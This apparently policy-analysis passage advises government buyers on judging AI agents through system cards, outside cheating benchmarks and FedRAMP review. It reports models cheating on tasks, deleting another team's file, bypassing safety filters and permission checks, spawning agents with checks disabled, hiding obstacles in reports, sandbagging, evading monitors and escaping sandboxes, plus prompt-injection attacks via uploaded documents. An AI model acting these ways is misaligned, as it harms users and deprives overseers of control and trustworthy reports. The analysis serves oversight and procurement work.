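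The write access matters more when the agent's actions are hard to undo. The agency could hold the agent's proposed changes in a queue before they take effect, or keep old versions of every record so that staff can restore them. A payment or a letter to a claimant is harder to take back. Canada's scale takes reversibility into account, with effects that are often brief and reversible for Level I decisions and often irreversible and perpetual for Level IV.

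In the fourth case, an integrator sells a claims assistant built on a well-documented model. It adds tools that search the agency's files, send email and issue small payments. The developer tested the model but not this combination. A claimant could upload a document containing hidden instructions for the assistant to email out another person's file. Whether the attack worked would depend on the model's resistance to such instructions, the integrator's filters and the permissions on the email tool. The developer's card could cover only the first of these.

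Added tools can also make the developer's capability finding less reliable. If an integrator connected protein-design software, the system might be more useful to a weapons programme than the model the developer tested. A claims assistant is unlikely to include such software, but it would be quite normal in a research agency.

An agency can test the combination of model and use even without access to the model itself. M-25-21 suggests querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. For an AI agent, the agency would need to check its actions as well as its text, since it might email the wrong person and then give a polite, accurate reply.

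*AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) sorts GSA's own uses of AI by how they connect to the agency's systems. General chatbots are in Tier 1; programs that call a model, including agents that chain tasks together, are in Tier 2; and AI embedded in existing tools is in Tier 3. Tier 3 includes both the face matching that helps people sign in to Login.gov, which is high-impact, and a system that routes help-desk tickets. Deeper integration often increases what can go wrong, but an official still has to assess who would be harmed.

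### When human review lowers the risk

Human review can catch a mistake before it affects anyone, but only if the reviewer has the time and records needed to disagree with the AI. M-25-21 says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. It is hard to decide when the AI's output is a principal basis for the result.

OPM, the federal personnel agency, has given the most detailed answer, which covers hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently checks the records and reasoning before adopting the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact despite the formal review step. The same applies if an official's written reason for rejecting a candidate restates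 the AI's reason and the official has not checked it against the application.

This distinction is sensible but hard to see from outside. An official who reads the AI's summary first and then skims the file might sincerely believe the review was independent. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being labeled high-impact.

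Agencies already use the exception. They reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 12% were high-impact, and that another 110 were presumed high-impact but agencies determined that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the principal-basis test, which she called "extremely narrow". Schneier complains in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that agencies apply the label inconsistently. If another agency did not label a similar use high-impact, a buyer should ask how it reached that conclusion.

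Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Canada's directive comes close to this. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and it covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The drawback is that more low-risk tools must be assessed, though the directive's four levels let Canada require less of them afterwards.

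Staffing cuts make the American test harder to meet. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would instead give agents minimal privileges, let them do the work and report back, and continuously monitor networks and tools. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

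Rojas's approach could work well for routine IT jobs, where narrow permissions limit the damage and staff can often reverse a mistake. It would help less with benefits decisions, because an agent allowed only to recommend refusals can still recommend the wrong ones, and network monitoring won't detect that. If an agency no longer has enough people to read the underlying files, Kupor's own reasoning implies that more of its AI uses are high-impact.

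### Versions built for government

Government customers do not always get the public version of a model, though some government products differ mainly in where they are hosted. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, let agencies run the service in their own Microsoft cloud environment. Moving a model does not change its capabilities, so the developer's capability finding should still apply. The safeguards might not all carry over, because some of the developer's filters and monitoring may run outside the model, so an agency has to ask which ones are included.

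A version built for government can behave differently from the public model. In June 2025, Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security customers and said they refuse less when working with classified information. This helps analysts whose ordinary work would otherwise trigger refusals, but it also changes refusal behavior, which a public system card describes. Anthropic said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, though the announcement gave no results.

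Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. The January 2026 version covers general-access models and acknowledges that some models with specialized training do not fully fit it. An agency buying one of those specialized models can't assume that Anthropic's public account of Claude's behaviour applies to that model.

A public card can cover a version with relaxed safeguards by naming it, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does. Neither the Claude Gov announcement nor the constitution extends a public card's coverage to the government models. A model with different training could also produce different results on the same tests. Unless a card names the government version, an agency should treat the card as evidence about a closely related model and ask which tests the developer repeated after changing the model.

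Anthropic limited Claude Gov to customers working in classified environments. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, so its seven practices would generally not apply to Claude Gov's use in those environments. Agencies using the version with the least public documentation therefore can't rely on the main civilian rules to make up for the missing information.

### Why the model's level can still matter

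An ordinary agency still has good reasons to care about the level. A foreign government could steal a highly capable model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act in ways nobody authorized. These dangers exist whether or not the agency's own work is dangerous.

*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential directive in June told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. But most agencies use a model over a network and never hold a copy, so a thief would have to break into the developer or its cloud provider to steal it. An agency's decision to use the model for press releases hardly changes the risk of theft. This would be different for an agency that hosted the model on its own servers. An agency with access to Mythos also has to protect its accounts,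 because a stolen login would give an attacker the model with relaxed safeguards.

An employee who wanted dangerous help from a publicly sold model could usually buy access at home. The agency adds to the danger when it provides something the employee could not buy, such as weaker filters, a pathogen database or a list of unpatched flaws in government networks. The declared level then matters because it indicates how much the model could help the employee misuse what the agency provides. The agency adds much less danger when it provides a chatbot with the public version's safeguards and no connection to sensitive data or systems.

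The case is strongest for agents that can act. Permissions protect an agency only if the agent can't get around them. A model that can discover and exploit unknown software flaws might use access to one server to gain access to many, either in pursuit of an unintended goal or by following instructions hidden in a file. An agency that plans to let such a model run code should isolate it more strictly than a weaker one, and should not rely on account settings alone.

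A buyer who looks only at the headline tier could miss the relevant finding, the one on cybersecurity or sabotage, especially with a developer such as Anthropic that has no cyber tier. A low tier is also little reassurance if the agent has broad write access, since deleting the wrong records takes no special skill.

For some agencies, the developer's scale and the government's scale overlap. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about the design, development or use of hazardous biological agents. A laboratory doing that work needs to know how much a model could help someone misuse the laboratory's materials, and the developer's biology finding is direct evidence of that. The laboratory still has to decide who may use the model, what equipment the model can control, and who checks its advice before anyone acts on it.

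## What a system card can and cannot show

A system card contains the evidence for a developer's declared safety level and results on many other subjects. An agency that plans to let an AI agent update case files may learn more from tests of how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle than from tests of its pathogen knowledge.

### What is in a card

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has more than 200 pages. A four-page summary and a short introduction come before seven sets of tests:

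| Part | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | Weapons, AI research and misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking skill, filters on hacking requests, attempts to get past the filters |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, hidden instructions in what an agent reads |
| Alignment | 49 | Deceiving users, ignoring limits, evading monitoring |
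| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, office work, science, medicine, languages |

The evidence for the declared level takes up less than a sixth of the document. For most agencies buying an agent, the parts on agentic safety and alignment matter more. While monitoring its own internal use of the model, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic puts these incidents at fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. At just under 0.01%, an agency could still see close to a hundred incidents in a million responses. Its rate could also differ, because its staff might use the model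 quite differently from Anthropic's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model respected warnings, how it dealt with users when its search tool was broken, and whether it would exploit a "honeypot", a planted opportunity to cheat, while working on hard hacking problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections for the biology tests behind High and Critical findings, so readers can see which results OpenAI used for each threshold.

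Developers choose what to include in a system card, and their choices vary. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on how agents handle unsafe requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, has no such section in the same place. A buyer who can't find a test should ask whether the developer ran it.

A card can also cover a finished product. OpenAI's July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card* described an agent along with its browser, terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI limited the terminal's network access and added safeguards for the risks these tools created. An agency buying an integrator's agent needs the same kind of information about the integrator's tools.

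### Questions to ask about each result

An official can put the same questions to any result in a card:

- Which version of the model did the developer test?
- Which safeguards were on?
- How hard did the testers try to draw out the behaviour they were looking for?
- Who ran the test?
- What has the developer held back?

Developers can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October. An agency that ordered "GPT-6 Sol" in September may therefore have read a card for a different version from the one it now runs. Cards can also contain errors. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" instead of "Fable". An official should ask the seller for the exact version and keep a dated copy of the card.

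A test measures what a model can do if its safeguards are off, and what a user is likely to get if they are on. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, but the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards. The institute warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment.

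Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 for some tests and Fable 5.1 for others, and marked which model each test used. But it says in one place that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it has "no safeguards", so an agency with access to Mythos should ask which filters remain. Safeguards can also include the instructions that come with a product. On claude.ai, Anthropic's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An agency that builds its own tool through a cloud platform writes its own instructions and can't assume it will get the same improvement.

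Testers who give up early will underestimate a model. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. On a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, this version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, which is separate from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. An official who looked only for crossed thresholds would miss this result, which Anthropic called inconclusive because the test no longer seemed hard enough and the people being manipulated were simulated.

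Test results also depend on the model's settings. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at "max" effort, then corrected this to "high". A buyer can't assume that test results at the highest setting show the most a model can do.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging). Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But it also found the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

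Small tests need extra caution. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether biology experiments will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The answers are therefore unlikely to be in the model's training data, but each result makes up almost 5% of the test.

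The developer usually runs the tests. Anthropic ran most of those in its September system card, and it gave outside evaluators different iterations of the model, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not. An outside result may therefore apply to a version that is not for sale. For other companies' models, Anthropic mostly took scores from the companies' own publications or public leaderboards, so two models in the same chart may not have been tested under the same conditions.

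Developers withhold many details about how they build models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the architecture, or the training data and methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Developers also have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since later models could learn published ones. Most agencies don't need a parameter count, but a benefits office has more reason to ask which languages the developer tested, because Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

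In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Anthropic's summary calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" on an outside benchmark of these attacks. That claim compares the model only with its predecessors and gives no failure rate. Later in the card, Anthropic reports separately on coding, computer use and browsing. An agency whose agent will read claimants' uploads should find the closest of these settings, check whether Anthropic tested Fable or Mythos, and then try attacks with its own kinds of document.

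### What smaller vendors disclose

The most detailed evidence on how vendors fill in such documents for governments comes from much smaller companies. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly American state and local governments. The coalition is unrelated to the research group GovAI. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form.

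The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also spent about 20 hours interviewing 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers independently scored the FactSheets on a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, giving one point for minimal disclosure, two for partial and three for substantive. They settled disagreements by discussion.

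Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". The vendor of a permit-review tool gave a better answer. It mentioned past project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities.

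Of the 39, 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some kind of measure. Other vendors gave a number that a reader couldn't interpret, such as 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", and none had used a public dataset. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports. A buyer would want to know that, but also whether the reports were correct.

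The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors saw the coalition's public registry of FactSheets as a way to attract customers, while agencies wanted evidence that a product was safe and suitable. Vendors also worried that competitors could get their answers through public-records requests. Many had built on another company's model and could not answer questions about its training. Not every buyer wanted technical detail. "I don't care about the programming," said a city finance specialist, who wanted to know how a product would solve the problem.

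Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works best as the start of a dialogue. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could then ask who does the reviewing and how often the reviewers overrule the AI. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that willingly gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use it as a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products on FactSheets alone, and suggest governments also use independent audits, pilots and their own tests.

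This is sensible advice, though the study did not measure whether agencies that asked follow-up questions made better purchases. Getting answers also takes some bargaining power. A city can probably get an engineer from a 30-person vendor on the phone, but a county that buys Claude through a reseller may never speak to anyone who tested the model.

### How far this applies to frontier developers

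None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees. Kuehnert and colleagues hypothesize that similar problems may affect model cards.

Their finding on training data also applies well to system cards. They quote a vendor that trained on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" as an example of language that could apply to almost any system. Anthropic's card refers to a "proprietary mix" of public internet content, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. This is a little more specific, but an official still couldn't tell what was in the datasets.

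The finding on performance applies poorly to Anthropic and OpenAI because they publish many numerical results. They also have far more staff and computing power for testing. Anthropic has legal obligations on risk assessment in California and the European Union, whereas the FactSheet is voluntary.

The small vendor may be more helpful on intended use, because the seller of a permitting tool can explain exactly what it is for. Anthropic's card includes tests of legal, medical and office tasks, but has no section on deciding benefit claims.

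Large developers also write with customers in mind. They can choose a flattering comparison instead of leaving a field blank. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and compared it with its own GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim may well be right, but a buyer also needs to know how often the new model fails.

### Outside tests of how agents behave

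Buyers can check a developer's account against tests that another organization ran on many models. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public set of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks include a reward hacking test that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

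Cheating rates for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The figures below come from Gray Swan's site and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
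| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Declared levels would not have predicted these differences in how often the models cheated. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz. An official who assumed that high levels meant an untrustworthy agent would have avoided the model that cheated least. GPT-6.2 Sol, which has the same levels except that it falls short of High for self-improvement, cheated about as rarely.

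The levels concern how much harm a model could do or help someone do, while Gray Swan measures how a model tends to behave at work. A developer could make a model more capable and better behaved at the same time. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks in July. All five tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute linked the cheating largely to the developers' training methods, and not just to the models' capability. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

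*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so an agency can't check an agent's conduct simply by asking it. Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. That same month, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's frontier red team, told colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

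The developer's name would have been a better guide to Gray Swan's results than the declared level, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. But Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer still has to look up the exact model. The alignment section of a system card is also more relevant than the declared level. Anthropic's covers reward hacking, for example, and OpenAI's includes its honeypot test. But each company designs its own tests, so a buyer can't use the cards to rank models from different companies.

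An agent that rarely cheats may still give an incomplete account of its work. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing what they had done. If an agent processing claims can't open a medical record, the caseworker needs to know.

The averages also don't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A 4% rate could come from a model that cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or from one that cheats every time in a single scenario out of 25. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for a buyer to judge whether the scenarios resemble the agency's work. A model that recognizes tests might do better in Gray Swan's scenarios than in a real office.

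Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating matters when the stakes are higher. This has some support. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Even if the argument were wrong, a 50% cheating rate on ordinary tasks would be a serious problem for an agency, because it is buying the agent to do those tasks.

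### How candid developers are

Developers do publish findings that could cost them sales. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It also disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and that it had then changed when the models refuse high-risk requests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

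OpenAI has also disclosed safety problems outside its release documents. In November 2026, it reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. In September, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to publish the finding about GPT-6 Astra, and shelving a model delays revenue.

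OpenAI published its disclosure about GPT-6 Astra two months after the model's system card, so an agency that read the card at release and never looked again would have missed it. OpenAI had already revised the card six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic revised its description of one set of safeguards two days after publishing the Fable 5 card. The companies deserve credit for these corrections, but a buyer who acts on the day of release is relying on a document that may still change.

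Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. Robinson was unusually well placed to judge how the safety reports were produced, so buyers have good reason to question OpenAI closely, but they can't tell from a complaint about culture which result to doubt.

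Officials can reasonably trust a developer's admission of a fault more than its statement that it found none. The developer has little to gain by inventing a fault, but it may have missed one or found it too late to include in the system card.

### The documents agencies already request

Under M-26-04, federal agencies request system cards only to check that a model is truth-seeking and neutral. The pages of Anthropic's September card closest to that purpose are the seven on political bias, social bias and elections and the five on honesty and made-up facts. A contracting officer could meet the memorandum's purpose by reading those twelve pages and never see the results on hidden instructions or ignored limits. An agency buying an AI agent should name those two subjects in its solicitation and ask for the results that apply to the version on offer.

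State and local governments can get broader advice from GovRAMP, which assesses cloud products for them. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), published in August, is a voluntary guide whose purpose is to make clear who is responsible for what. GovRAMP describes it as neither a checklist nor a guarantee of security. It recommends asking for documents that vendors may already have, in place of another questionnaire or alongside one:

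- evidence of alignment with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework
- the vendor's published model card
- the GovAI Coalition's vendor template
- a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI

GovRAMP also suggests questions that buyers can't answer from a system card that covers only the model. Some are about data, such as how long the vendor keeps what users enter and whether the vendor trains on it. Others are about the agent's powers, such as whether it can change settings and make decisions or only read and summarize, and whether a person must confirm consequential actions. GovRAMP wants an engineer who knows how the product works at the meeting, rather than a sales contact.

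Several questions cover how much notice the vendor gives before it replaces a model, and whether the agency can delay the update or go back to the earlier version. GovRAMP considers an answer strong if administrators can stay on a version or return to one. An agency with that right can keep running the model whose system card it has read, at least until it has read the new model's card.

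## What government IT accreditation examines

Even after reading a system card, an agency can't use an AI agent until an official grants an authorization to operate, usually with the help of a FedRAMP assessment if the agent runs in the cloud. This approval mostly concerns the computers, accounts and procedures around the model, though a buyer could easily mistake it for an independent assessment of the model itself.

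### The steps to an authorization

Federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has seven steps. For an agent that reads and updates benefit files, they would go roughly like this:

1. Prepare: the agency names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize: staff list the kinds of information the agent will handle and rate the system under FIPS 199.
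3. Select: staff take the matching set of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, and adjust it to the system.
4. Implement: engineers put the controls in place and describe them in a system security plan.
5. Assess: an assessor checks whether the controls work as described and reports any weaknesses.
6. Authorize: a senior official reads the plan, the assessor's report and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses, then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk.
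7. Monitor: staff keep checking the system while it runs.

The official can refuse the system or approve it on conditions, such as read-only access for the first three months. The official can also read a system card first, and would be wise to do so before letting an agent change benefit records, but none of the seven steps requires it. An agency could complete them all without finding out how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document.

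### What FedRAMP decides

Since 2011, FedRAMP has worked with agencies and outside assessors to evaluate cloud services against "a common baseline of security controls", according to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*. Agencies reuse the evidence from these evaluations.

In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed its "authorizations" "certifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the old word could be confused with an agency's authorization to operate. Low, Moderate and High became Classes B, C and D, and the new Class A is for providers working towards one of the others. Older documents, including OpenAI's April announcement, use the old terms.

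The new word is also more accurate. FedRAMP's *The Shared Responsibility Model* states that the programme does not determine whether a provider is "secure enough" for government use. FedRAMP collects information under common rules, and each agency decides what to do with it. If a provider breaks the rules, FedRAMP can request a fix and eventually revoke the certification, but it has no contract with the provider and cannot force a correction.

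### The traditional route and 20x

On the traditional route, a provider first needs an agency to sponsor it. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Playbook*, after some preparation, an assessor does a full security assessment. The agency reviews the results, discusses them with the assessor, and waits for the provider to fix problems. It then signs an authorization to operate, and FedRAMP does its own review. This route is called Rev5 because providers must account for individual controls from the fifth revision of SP 800-53. FedRAMP has since added a version of Rev5 that needs no sponsor.

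GSA announced the other route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It needs no sponsor and is based on Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of results the provider must achieve. The full text of one is "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." Providers build automated checks to show that each statement is true of their service.

In its consolidated rules, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks per indicator and six months of past results for Class C. Class D requires four checks and 18 months of results. A new service without that much history can get its first certification by agreeing to collect those results. The provider must have verified its evidence within the past seven days, and for Classes B to D an independent assessor must have finished an assessment within the past three months.

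Class A requires much less. A provider can qualify with a recent assessment under another scheme, such as the commercial SOC 2 standard, and a FedRAMP assessor does not have to review the package. An official who hears that a product is "FedRAMP certified" should ask which class it holds.

Very few AI products have completed the full FedRAMP 20x process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B from the pilot. Anthropic and other companies had products still in the process.

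### What the assessors look at

The provider chooses and pays its own assessor, though FedRAMP must recognize the firm. The assessor verifies that the provider has built what its documents describe and validates that the result works as intended. FedRAMP tells assessors to do this on the running service by inspecting settings, watching live processes and questioning engineers, since a document can't prove that a safeguard exists. The provider puts the assessor's findings in its certification package, and the assessor must confirm that the provider hasn't changed their meaning.

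This check is more thorough than a vendor questionnaire, but the method is new. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors in the 20x Moderate pilot, which had 14 qualifying submissions, liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover.

FedRAMP also announced in December 2025 that it would itself assess the first three AI services on its priority list, at the Low level (FedRAMP, 2025). This avoids having vendors pay their own assessors, but it leaves no separate assessor who might disagree with the body granting the approval.

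FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) currently lists 46 indicators in ten groups, covering areas such as staff training, account management, network traffic, logging, backups, encryption and suppliers. Some are quite demanding. For example, providers must keep reviewing whether each user or device has access only to what it needs, and must monitor third-party software for newly discovered flaws.

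None of the 46 covers how a model behaves. A provider could meet them all even if its model invented case law or deleted files to finish a task sooner. FedRAMP doesn't check whether a payroll service calculates tax correctly either. But unlike payroll software, which generally makes the same calculation every time, an agent may handle the same task differently on another day.

### What an agency inherits and what it must supply

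An agency can inherit a control that its provider already operates. The agency's security plan then records that it relies on the provider for that control. For example, an agency using ChatGPT can inherit OpenAI's encryption of stored data and its limits on what OpenAI staff can see.

FedRAMP tells agencies to configure identity, logging, monitoring, data protection, incident response, records and privacy for their own use, and to authorize the whole system that uses the cloud service, not just the service itself. For an AI agent that processes claims, staff would have to decide who can give it work, which files it can open, which actions need a person's approval and who reads the logs. These choices largely determine how much harm a misbehaving agent can do, and the agency makes them after the FedRAMP review is finished.

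How many controls an agency inherits also depends on the product. OpenAI operates the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT, but an agency that runs ChatGPT Gov in its own cloud has to operate more of the controls itself.

An integrator's product also relies on another company's services. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed the outside services within each product's assessed scope and shown which ones FedRAMP has certified. An official can check there whether a claims assistant sends its data to a certified model service.

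### How AI services got priority

In August 2025, FedRAMP moved some AI services to the front of the queue. The federal Chief Information Officers Council had urgently requested this for chatbots that government employees would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. The service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on, access by role and usage analytics
- keep customers' data separate, and not let anything a model learned from it leave the customer's environment without permission
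- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have the council's specific recommendation
- be on GSA's schedule of approved vendors
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria covers model safety. The data criterion comes closest because it covers training, but its purpose is confidentiality. A company's place in the queue did not depend on which risk tier it had assigned its model, or on whether it had a safety framework.

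FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the list on 2 September 2025. OpenAI planned to finish the Low authorization by early November, but FedRAMP's marketplace entry for the company gives a certification date of 9 January 2026. The government was shut down for about six weeks in between.

### What OpenAI's authorization covers

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for two products, ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into other software. OpenAI said the evidence consisted of security indicators, automated validation and continuing visibility into how it operates the service. It also said that use still depended on each agency's own policies and authorization decisions.

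The authorization applies to a separate version of each product. Programmers must send requests to a designated government address, and requests from a government account to the commercial address fail. An agency whose staff use ordinary ChatGPT accounts is therefore not using the authorized version, even though the screen may look much the same.

The approval covers the service, and OpenAI can change the models inside it. In April, the most powerful model available to agencies was GPT-5.5. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that OpenAI added the GPT-5.6 models in August, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. A model can behave very differently in a hacking test and in an office, so the attack doesn't show that the government version was unsafe. But FedRAMP's indicators included no test that would help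 an official judge whether such an attack could happen in an agency.

The range of models available to government has kept growing, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* now lists every "flagship" GPT model in the commercial API. Most agencies reading this will be considering models released after the April authorization. Because the authorization still counts after OpenAI replaces a model, it gives buyers only limited evidence of how the new model behaves.

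The features have changed too. An earlier copy of OpenAI's help page listed Work mode as "coming soon" and limited the desktop tools to a command-line coding program. The desktop product now includes Work mode, Codex mode, automations and plug-ins, while the web version still offers only chat. An agency that authorized a chatbot in the spring could now have a product that can act on its own. Its security officer would need to check which features are on and whether the agency's original risk decision covered them.

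The authorization gives an agency good reason to conclude that OpenAI controls access to the service, records changes, and has a tested way of recovering from failures. OpenAI also promises not to train its models on government customers' data. But the authorization is not evidence for or against OpenAI's declared safety levels, and it does not show that an agent will stay within a caseworker's instructions.

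### One agent failure, control by control

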